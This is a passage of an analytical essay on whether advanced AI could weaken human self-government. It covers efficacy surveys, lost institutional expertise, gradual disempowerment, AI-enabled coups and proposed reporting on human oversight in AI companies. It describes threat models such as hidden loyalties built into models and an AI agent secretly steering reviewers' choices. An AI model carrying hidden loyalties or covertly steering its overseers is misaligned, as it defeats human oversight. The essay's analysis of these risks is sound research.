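Some direct evidence supports the other half of Mill's argument, that taking part in public decisions develops people. Mill thought that serving on juries and in parish offices broadened the minds of English shopkeepers and clerks, because it made them weigh interests other than their own. John Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had served on a criminal jury that reached a verdict voted more often afterwards than those whose trial ended without one. Since jurors don't choose how their trial ends, this is fairly good evidence that deliberating has an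 effect. But it is evidence that jurors became more active, not that they became better at deciding. Juries might also well survive longer than parliaments if an AI took over public decisions.

### Governments that hired consultants

A people's ability to govern depends on its institutions as well as its voters, and governments have already relied heavily on outside expertise. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that because officials learn by doing, governments that give their work to consultants lose the ability to do it and may in time be unable to judge whether it was done well. Theodore Agnew, a British minister responsible for government efficiency, complained in 2020 that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its best people of the most challenging work. An Australian government audit found that in 2021–22 the federal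 government used the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time outside workers, more than a third of the number of public servants it employed.

None of this measures the ability to decide. Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues came closer in *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (2019), a study of 120 English hospital trusts over four years. Trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient afterwards. But hospitals already in trouble have more reason to hire consultants, and inefficiency doesn't necessarily mean that managers have lost the ability to run a hospital themselves.

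Britain's Astute submarine programme is a clearer case of lost expertise, although it involved a contractor rather than consultants. In the 1990s the Ministry of Defence gave a private company much more responsibility for the design and cut its own technical staff. According to a 2011 history by the research organisation RAND, the ministry no longer had enough expertise to oversee the work properly. The company also lacked experience, because Britain had gone so long without designing a submarine. The first boat was years late, and engineers from the American firm Electric Boat had to help.

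In this case expertise disappeared mainly because people left and nobody replaced them. The hypothetical town lost its expertise the same way when it dismissed its engineers. Even if the Polish result is entirely right, the doctors still found about four fifths as many adenomas without AI, whereas a clinic that dismissed its doctors would find none. Studies of individual skill may therefore miss the larger danger that institutions will stop employing people who can do the work, or stop training new ones.

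The comparison with AI is still weak in several ways. Consultants take what they learn with them when they leave, while a government that ran its own AI could keep a full record of its work and use it to train staff. But consultants are expensive, which gives finance ministries a regular reason to stop using them, and a cheap AI would not create that pressure. Voters in these countries also never lost the ability to judge the results, since they could see that the submarines were late.

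Governments have also recovered lost expertise. After years of outsourcing its computer systems, Britain set up the Government Digital Service in 2011 and hired people who could build them. It could do this because private companies had kept employing and training such people. If the government and private companies had both replaced them with AI, there would have been far fewer to hire.

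## Does superior AI weaken people's confidence that they can govern themselves?

Rebuilding lost expertise requires people who believe they can do the work, and taking decisions back from an AI requires a similar belief among the public. Even with the legal authority and enough skilled people, the public would probably not try if most citizens expected to make those decisions badly.

Political scientists have measured part of this belief, called political efficacy, since the 1950s. Internal efficacy is people's confidence that they can understand politics and take part competently. External efficacy is their belief that the government will respond if they do. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey series, measures internal efficacy by asking whether politics sometimes seems too complicated for "a person like me" to understand. For external efficacy, it asks whether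 people like the respondent have any say in what the government does. Some researchers also ask about the efficacy of groups. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, combined a measure of individual efficacy with one of the power of younger generations.

Someone who knows what the council should do but expects it to ignore them has high internal and low external efficacy. Low external efficacy is common and often has nothing to do with AI. In a recent international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, 48.7% of people said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything.

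The standard survey questions don't measure whether respondents think people in general could govern well, or whether a machine would do it better. Polls about rule by AI come closer, but most don't separate doubt about people's ability to govern from distrust of politicians.

### Replacing politicians

Suppose a pollster asks residents of the hypothetical town whether an AI would make better decisions than the water board. One resident says yes because the board members take bribes. Another says yes because a modern water system has become too complicated for any group of people to run. Only the second resident has lost confidence in self-government, since the first would be just as happy with an honest board.

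Distrust of politicians is widespread enough to explain a lot of support for AI, because an AI can compare well with them without seeming very wise. The American polling centre AP-NORC (2026) reported in September that only 10% of US adults think policymakers' decisions are always or often based on facts.

IE University in Spain polled people about replacing politicians with AI well before today's AI existed. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that a quarter of the 2,500 adults the university polled in seven European countries would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. The figure of 51% of Europeans that Lechterman cites comes from the university's 2021 survey. According to NBC Washington, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In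 the United States, 60% were opposed.

The 2019 and 2021 questions were different, so support didn't necessarily double. The 2019 question was about AI making decisions instead of politicians. In 2021, respondents could choose to keep some of their politicians and get rid of others, which many voters might like regardless of who got the seats. The national figures are also rough. If the sample was spread evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, and its result could easily be off by six percentage points.

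In the same survey, IE University found that only a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a human civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a visa to work abroad. This suggests that many respondents were mainly unhappy with politicians, since civil servants should have done about as badly as legislators if people had lost faith in human judgement generally. In Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), Oscar Jonsson, who directed the university's research centre, mentions both a perception that politics is getting worse and a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". Only the second would be a loss of confidence in self-government.

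Pollsters could distinguish dislike of politicians from doubt about self-government by changing the alternative to AI. They could ask half the sample to choose between an AI and the current legislature, and the other half to choose between an AI and a group of ordinary citizens with time and expert advice. If the AI did much worse against the citizens, its support against the legislature came mostly from dislike of politicians.

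### Better decisions, but not on our behalf

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues surveys recruit people online in almost 70 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of the 1,052 participants in the fourth round believed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. About 30% more people trusted their chatbot than trusted their elected representative. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37% for the question about decisions, but the project's review of its year, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for what looks like the same question about local representatives. One figure may be a mistake, or a small change in wording may have made a large difference, so neither deserves much weight.

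The ninth round, with 1,103 participants, is more informative because it asked people what they wanted AI to do:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How would you most like community decisions to be handled? | AI helps me understand the issues, and I decide | 49.7% |
| | A human decides on my behalf | 8.4% |
| | An AI decides on my behalf | 3.7% |
| If AI decided more accurately than humans, when should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | Never | 65.8% |
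| If AI decided more accurately than humans, when should it set criminal sentences? | Never | 70.6% |

People can evidently think that AI would decide better and still not want it to decide. The project reports that 36.6% of participants think AI could decide better than elected representatives. Even if that group included everyone who wanted an AI to decide for them, about nine in ten of its members wanted something else. The comparison is rough, because the 36.6% may come from an earlier round with different participants, and because community decisions differ from national ones.

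Many participants also favored human decisions for a reason that didn't depend on human skill. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that people should make the decision because people, unlike the AI, are affected by it. Someone who believes this could still think that people should govern themselves even if AI outperformed them at everything. But it is easy to accept in a survey that AI is more accurate, and people might answer differently after watching an AI outperform their government for ten years. The sample also isn't representative of any country. Participants tended to live in cities and spend a lot of time online, and two thirds were under 35.

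### Opposition to AI rule

In the newest American poll on handing control to AI, Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 67% have a negative view of an AI-run future, and 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Respondents were judging futures that AI companies describe as success, not disaster scenarios.

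Teslo concludes that Americans reject even "AI gone right", and the numbers support this. The numbers are weaker evidence that Americans are confident they can govern themselves, because people might want humans in charge either because they think humans govern well or because they are afraid of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone with that concern has a good reason to reject AI rule even if they think very little of voters.

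A vote at a workshop on AI and democracy came closer to testing confidence in people's judgment. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that 57 participants voted on 33 statements. They disagreed most with the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. The result is encouraging, but people who attend such a workshop probably believe in democracy more than most.

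None of these surveys shows whether confidence is falling, because none repeated the same question over several years with the same people or similar samples. AP-NORC did repeat some questions about judging information, which is part of internal efficacy. In 2026, 37% of Americans said it was easy to know whether information is true, and 62% said it was easy to tell fact from opinion. Both figures had changed little since 2024, while daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11%. With so few daily users, even a large effect on them would hardly have moved the national figures.

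### Experiments on legitimacy

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, used an experiment to compare how people react to the same European Union decision when it is made by politicians alone, by an algorithm alone, or by politicians who receive an algorithm's suggestions. Starke and Lünich distinguished between "input" legitimacy (whether citizens have a say), "throughput" legitimacy (the quality of the process), and "output" legitimacy (whether decisions achieve their goals and whether people like the results).

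*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, summarises findings that people in Germany saw decisions by AI as less legitimate overall, but more legitimate when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. They consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

This seems to conflict with the 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans said they would give parliamentary seats to an AI. But an AI with some of the seats would still share power with human legislators, so the survey may have measured support for something closer to the mixed arrangement. The experiment also compared AI with politicians, so it can't show what people think of their own ability to govern. And its participants had never seen an AI prove a famous theorem. Researchers should repeat it with an AI that has a long record of good decisions, because confidence is most likely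 to fall in that case.

### Three ways to lose confidence

People might lose confidence by comparing themselves with a better performer. The water board's members stopped objecting because the machine's plans nearly always turned out better than theirs. Their own judgement had not got worse, but they had started to measure it against a higher standard. If it had been good enough to run the town before, it still was. They would have been right to conclude that the AI was better at planning, but wrong to conclude from this alone that they could no longer plan adequately.

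Comparison with superior AI doesn't always discourage people. Professional Go players, for example, improved after a machine beat them. But a Go player must still choose every move in a match, while a board member can stop objecting. The Global Dialogues results suggest that comparison alone has not so far persuaded many people to give up decisions.

A belief that handover is inevitable, like the "silent consensus" that Ball describes, weakens external efficacy instead. Suppose the town's council will cancel its contract for the AI if 5,000 residents sign a petition. Eight thousand residents want to cancel it, but each will sign only if the petition seems to have a chance. If they all hear that the decision has already been made, hardly anyone will sign. The contract will then continue because residents believed it would, even though none of them became less capable or changed their mind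 about AI.

The AI developer who told Teslo that there was no other option sounded resigned, as if someone else had already decided. It isn't clear how far this attitude has spread beyond the industry. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. That shows what they want, but people who feel powerless might be especially likely to choose a hypothetical button. Pollsters should also ask whether people think voters or governments could stop AI from advancing.

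People might also lose confidence because of the way others talk about human abilities. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, makes this argument about the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She thinks the word means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, as well as being stronger. Nobody calls an aeroplane superhuman for being faster than a runner. Vallor argues that AI systems have no feelings, consciousness or moral intelligence, so calling them superhuman implies that these things are not an important part of being human, and that a person is mainly a slow machine for completing tasks.

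Vallor traces this view to how AI researchers define their goals. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work", which leaves out playing with a child. Vallor thinks such definitions are damaging how people understand themselves. When she tells an audience that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of words, someone usually answers, in all seriousness, "But so are we." If people believe this, they have less reason to think their own judgement deserves special respect.

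The word "superhuman" may be accurate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Vallor challenged at a conference in 2023, defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". A system could meet this definition without being able to love or grieve, just as a chess program can be called superhuman without either ability. Bengio also asked why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain does. Vallor grants that brains may be computers of some kind, but answers that human intelligence involves much more than today's AI can do.

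Bengio's definition is clear enough, and the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to deny that AI outperforms people at some very difficult tasks. People who need to regulate such systems should have a word for that. Vallor could accept this and still be right that many listeners hear more in "superhuman" than Bengio means by it. She argues that people can warn about dangerous AI without the word, and they could say "better than any human at chess" instead.

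Vallor's evidence that the word "superhuman" weakens people's confidence is mostly what people have said to her at talks. Researchers could test the effect cheaply by describing the same AI to some people as "superhuman" and to others as "more accurate than experts at forecasting demand", then asking both groups the standard questions about efficacy. Vallor expects some people to react the other way. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that people came to value cooking more after the microwave threatened to replace it. They might likewise come to value public argument more if AI threatens to replace it.

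Vallor's point matters most when people apply the word "superhuman" to governing. A superhuman forecaster can predict how much water the town will need, but deciding who should go without takes more than forecasting. Calling the whole system superhuman makes it easier to forget the difference between the two tasks.

### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians have had to compare themselves with superior AI sooner than most people. Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in October 2026. They asked respondents whether their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had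 risen.

*AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports a striking result, but it is about careers rather than confidence in self-government. The 70% figure records only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to do so. Participation was voluntary, and the most worried people may have been keener to answer.

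People can see their career prospects worsen without losing confidence in their own judgement. According to Radar Digital, 76.3% of survey respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job. 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, includes one respondent's explanation that a university might spend $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher or $2,000 on AI for a professor. A young mathematician who expects the university to choose the AI has a good reason to leave, even if they think that choice is a mistake.

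Some of the other answers come closer to a loss of confidence. Romero reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research, against 10% who felt more motivated. Woodruff told *Scientific American* that a young colleague had described feeling useless. But people who enjoyed being the first to prove something might lose motivation without doubting their ability. More than half of respondents said they would leave if the only work left was digesting and explaining proofs by AI. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty; solving problems came third. This suggests that they don't want to become the machine's assistants, but they may still believe they could do that work well.

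Mathematicians have also defended their right to decide what mathematics is for. In September, according to 凤凰网, more than 20 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours, warned technology companies not to treat unsolved problems merely as benchmarks. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed their declaration within days. In November the German Mathematical Society stated that mathematicians do much more than check what machines produce. People who had lost confidence in their collective judgement would probably not do this. But the signatories may be more senior and secure than the students in the survey, and they may be defending their authority because they feel they are losing it.

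In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and vision. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about AI. So the field's reaction is mixed, and the interviews can't show how many mathematicians trust human judgement less than they did. A yearly survey could track this by asking mathematicians whether people or AI should choose which problems the field works on.

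Even a clear loss of confidence among mathematicians might not spread to voters. Mathematicians trained to prove theorems, and many care a great deal about being good at it. Few voters ever thought they were among the best in the world at politics, so they have less to lose from a comparison with AI.

### Does using AI lower political efficacy?

No published study appears to show that using AI lowers political efficacy. Researchers have measured skill loss in individuals, but people can lose skill without noticing, as the Turkish pupils did.

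The closest evidence is about political campaigns. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested reactions to outreach by AI in the United States and Britain. AI made almost no difference to people's willingness to participate. It slightly increased their sense that their freedom was threatened, by 0.11 standard deviations in the United States and 0.17 in Britain. Outreach that tried to persuade people increased it much more, by about 0.5 standard deviations. But AI made people see the outreach as less acceptable by about as much as persuasion did. People can feel threatened without feeling incapable, and the threat could even make them more determined to take part.

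Other experiments measure what AI can persuade people to think or do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, while *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found little change in opinions over a longer period. But someone persuaded by a chatbot to sign a petition may feel no more able to influence politics than before.

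AI might also raise efficacy. In the ninth Global Dialogues round, 77.2% of respondents said they would be more likely to participate in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what it would mean for their household. Many of them said they needed information to be sure their decision was reasonable. This may reflect low internal efficacy, or low confidence in their own ability to understand and take part in politics, which AI could help with. However, people often say they will take part and then don't.

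A proper test would randomly assign some people to use AI for several months when deciding how to vote or what to tell their council, and would ask everyone the efficacy questions before and after. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation. They should also compare an AI that explains the issues with one that recommends an answer, since people who get only the answer may feel better informed without becoming more confident that they could decide alone.

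## Could people lose control without ever deciding to give it up?

People could stay confident that they can govern themselves, and keep every legal right to do so, but still lose control because institutions no longer need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to humanity as a whole. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with AI one job at a time, each for ordinary reasons, until people had little influence over the institutions around them. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone choosing a handover like the one Bentham's Bulldog favours.

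### How the argument works

Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses mostly sell to the people whose work they pay for. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Ideas need people to spread them, so a cult that kills its members tends to die out.

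AI could end institutions' need for people's work and cooperation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, it can also do the jobs people would have moved to. A company could then ignore a strike, and a government with AI-controlled weapons could ignore police officers who refused to fire on a crowd. These institutions would have less reason to treat people well, though nothing would force them to treat people worse.

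Institutions can depend on people without serving them, though. Slave-owners depended on their slaves. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on why states educate their citizens, argues that governments often built schools after civil wars to teach children obedience. But the argument that people could lose control requires only that dependence limits how badly an institution can treat them. An institution that depends on people has to keep enough of them alive and risks losing their cooperation. AI could remove that limit by making institutions less dependent on people.

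Competition would push people out even of institutions that wanted to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of rivalry between states, which concludes that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One keeps people in most jobs and grows by 2% a year, while the other replaces them with AI and grows by 6%. After 20 years the second country has an economy more than twice as large as the first's and can probably afford a much stronger army.

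Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to explain why the pressure grows as less human work remains. If AI does a share $p$ of the work, and does it $s$ times as fast as people did, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI does its share of a project in almost no time, the project finishes twice as fast as before when people still do half of the work, ten times as fast when they do a tenth, and a hundred times as fast when they do a hundredth. Removing the last few human steps therefore adds the most speed, and those steps are likely to be the checks and approvals that keep people in control.

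Losses in one area would also speed up losses in others. Suppose a freight company replaces its drivers with AI and spends some of the savings on lobbying against a tax on AI. The drivers have less money to lobby for the tax. If AI also produces most of what they read and watch, they may find it harder to persuade anyone that the tax matters. The government could help by paying them an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to protect their interests while AI was also making the state need them less.

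In the milder outcome, people would be richer than today but would no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They give no probability, and each step from one outcome to the next needs its own evidence.

### States that can live without taxpayers

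Some governments get most of their money without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call such countries "rentier states", and the usual examples depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show what might happen if AI businesses produced most of a country's wealth.

Suppose a government spends 100 billion a year and raises 80 billion of it by taxing its citizens' wages and purchases. If a quarter of the citizens refuse to pay, it loses 20 billion, so it has to negotiate with them. If AI companies instead pay 90 billion and citizens pay 10 billion, the same tax strike costs the government only 2.5 billion. The government can also use the companies' money to buy the loyalty of generals and powerful families, as oil states do.

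Research on this "resource curse" offers the argument moderate support. Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to be ruled by autocrats. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had challenged this kind of comparison a year earlier in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the curse appears only after the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits.

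*Keeping the Public Purse* (Laura Paler, 2013) describes an experiment in an Indonesian district that prompted some people to think of the district's budget as coming from their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those prompted to think about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. This supports the idea that taxpayers watch their government more closely, although a single prompt in a survey is very different from living for decades without taxes.

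The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is much stronger than the evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. It also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so it never became a pure rentier state. Several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are old democracies, and Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

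The comparison understates the danger in one respect. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries, staff its prisons and guard its ruler, and any of them might refuse. A government with good enough AI might not need those people either.

Oil and AI also differ in who gets the money. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that oil caused political damage once the state owned it. AI profits go first to private companies. A government that got most of its revenue from a few of them might become less independent, because it would need to keep them. Citizens would lose influence in either case, but here the companies' owners would gain it.

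### What is happening inside AI companies

No country has yet gone through anything like this process, so the nearest evidence comes from the companies that build AI. Claude now writes over 90% of the code at Anthropic, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures come from 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site about Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator.

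The volume of code is a poor measure of how much AI matters. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before November 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 times or 3 times. It also found that AI mostly helped researchers and could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

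IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into types. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work was automated. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise. No type of work was fully autonomous. Claude graded its own role, and outsiders cannot easily check the result, though the estimate may well be roughly right.

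AI is also taking on more of the thinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Competition gives the companies a strong reason to continue. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time if nobody had to answer. Dario Amodei has called for AI companies to slow down together, which suggests he thinks a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage.

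All this fits the claim that competition pushes people out, but AI companies are unusually likely to hand work to AI. Their work is mostly software, which AI does well, and their staff know the technology better than anyone. They also want to automate their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* openly describes "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems", and OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher. A hospital or a tax office might adopt AI far more slowly.

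The figures also don't show that anyone has lost the power to reverse course. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that important decisions, such as whether to release a model, are increasingly passing to AI, but their evidence is weaker, since people still approve releases. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the direction. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

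### What Apollo Research wants governments to know

At present each company decides what to publish about this, and measures it in its own way. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common standard. Companies would report to the government, publicly or in confidence, and independent assessors would check what they reported. The proposed measures cover how companies review the work of AI agents and who makes the decisions:

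| What companies would report | How they could measure it |
|---|---|
| How many problems everyone misses | The share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers |
| How long a problem lasts | The time from an AI agent's action to a warning, then to a human review, then to a fix |
| How much research AI leads | A level of automation for each type of task, with a flag where AI leads every task in a line of research |
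| What AI can use without permission | The computing power, training runs and tests open to AI agents |
| Which decisions only people may make | A list, which might include large training runs, releases and shutdowns |
| Whether people really make those decisions | The share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people reject |
| Whether AI has made any of them anyway | A description of each case |

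The flag for fully AI-led research matters because an average can hide such research. Suppose a company has four lines of research of equal size. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks in each line, people are involved in all four. If AI leads every task in one line and none in the others, the average is still 25%, but one part of the company may be improving AI with very little human direction.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. A company could therefore keep a person in charge of every major decision and still get the AI's choice most of the time. Reviewers with too much to read would be even more likely to go along with the AI. Planting flaws in the AI's proposals would test whether reviewers still check what they approve. American airport security does something similar by projecting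 images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

The proposed measures would give useful early warning, but they cover only AI companies. Similar measures for a ministry would show whether officials ever reject an AI's draft and whether the ministry could still write its own. Apollo tests AI companies' monitoring systems, so it might gain work from rules that require outside checks, but the measures are still sensible.

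### Would institutions and voters keep up?

Critics doubt that AI will spread through society as fast as Kulveit and colleagues' argument seems to require. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, even when a new technology is clearly better. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, legislators will have several election cycles to notice problems and pass laws.

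Having more time to respond helps only if people use it. The hypothetical town had nine years, and nobody on its board saw any single change as a reason to stop. Slow change can also make a loss harder to notice, because each generation gets used to what it grew up with. But the town's board faced no organised opposition. In a whole country, the people who lost their jobs would have votes, unions and allies in parliament, and would probably complain loudly.

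*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while AI still needed people to work with it, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The technical record of 2026 gives little reason to expect progress to stop on its own, but governments could stop it. The argument for gradual loss of control therefore partly assumes that they will fail to do so.

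*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that control over AI may still be good enough even if AI's abilities grow faster than people's means of controlling it. A town can stay dry while its river rises faster than its flood wall if the wall was high to begin with. Control may also be too weak even when AI's abilities have stopped outpacing it, just as a town can flood when its river is no longer rising faster than its wall.

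Voters might also keep their power even if nobody needed their work. Retired people pay less tax on wages than workers and would be no use in an army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that a vote can protect people with little economic power, but it is weaker evidence about a society in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position. Today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and human officials count the votes and send the payments.

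Kulveit and colleagues doubt that laws would hold for long, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by getting round it. A country that taxed AI heavily might also lose the industry to other countries. But countries can usually keep some costly rules and still compete. Denmark has high taxes and powerful unions and is still rich, and nearly every rich country bans child labour without suffering for it. Such rules survive partly because they cost little or even make workers more productive. A rule that kept people in jobs that AI did ten times better would be much more expensive, and so harder to keep.

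Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI would probably need international agreement, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that none can be found, since few people had worked on the problem when they wrote.

### The danger from a few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have a different worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report: that a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed many helpers, who could refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

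AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might stay hidden as the model spread into the army and the civil service. Or the leaders of one company or government project could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan the takeover, hack their opponents' systems and design weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful abilities among several independent groups.

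History makes this danger easier to believe in than gradual disempowerment. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. There is no known case of a whole society, including its rulers, losing control to the institutions it had built. But coups have been very rare in rich, established democracies, where most leading AI companies are based.

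Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment doesn't require ambitious people or a plan. A successful coup would end self-government but leave a few people in power. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, even the owners of AI companies would eventually lose control. The researchers point to English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to factory owners. Because the landowners lost influence to other people, the example is better evidence that rulers can change than that human rule could end.

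The two dangers could make each other worse. A government that had gradually replaced its soldiers and officials would be much easier to seize, because fewer people could refuse to help. The remedies may also conflict. Putting all powerful AI under one authority would reduce the competition that pushes people out, but whoever captured that authority would control all of that AI. Spreading AI among many groups would make a coup harder but would intensify the competition.

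For now, a few people using AI to rule the rest seems a more likely danger than gradual disempowerment, because it takes fewer steps and people have often tried to seize power. But gradual disempowerment may be harder to recover from, since there would be no dictator to overthrow.

### Signs to look for

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how many major business decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws become. Rising wages would not show that people were safe. In a model they present, wages rise at first, because people become more valuable in the tasks that AI can't yet do, and then collapse before AI can do everything. Even then, the fall in wages would not show that people had lost political influence.

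A better test is whether voters still get what they want when it costs AI businesses money. Researchers could collect a few hundred proposals on which most voters disagreed with those businesses, and count how often the voters won. They would need to compare this with figures from before AI, because ordinary voters may not have had much influence then. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after controlling for what rich people and organised interests wanted. Other researchers dispute this, partly because average and rich Americans usually want the same things. A fall in voters' success rate as governments came to depend on AI companies for revenue would be strong evidence that the process was under way, if the rate fell most in the countries that depended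 on them most. A steady rate over ten years of rapid automation would be strong evidence against it.

Failed attempts to take work back from AI would also be a warning. Suppose several governments decided to return welfare decisions to human officials, but each gave up because it could no longer find the staff or tolerate the delay. That would show that they depended on AI, even if ministers still had the legal power to choose. If most such attempts succeeded without unreasonable expense or disruption, people would still have control in practice.

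To distinguish gradual disempowerment from rule by a few, researchers could look at who can still change an AI company's course. If its chief executive can order a costly change and the company complies, people still hold power, though perhaps very few of them. If executives, shareholders and regulators all want the same change and none can make it happen, Kulveit and colleagues' explanation becomes much more likely.

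The competition step may be the first to be tested. If an AI company restored human review to work that its agents now do alone, and stayed among the leaders for several years despite the slower pace, that would show that competition leaves more room for human control than the argument assumes.

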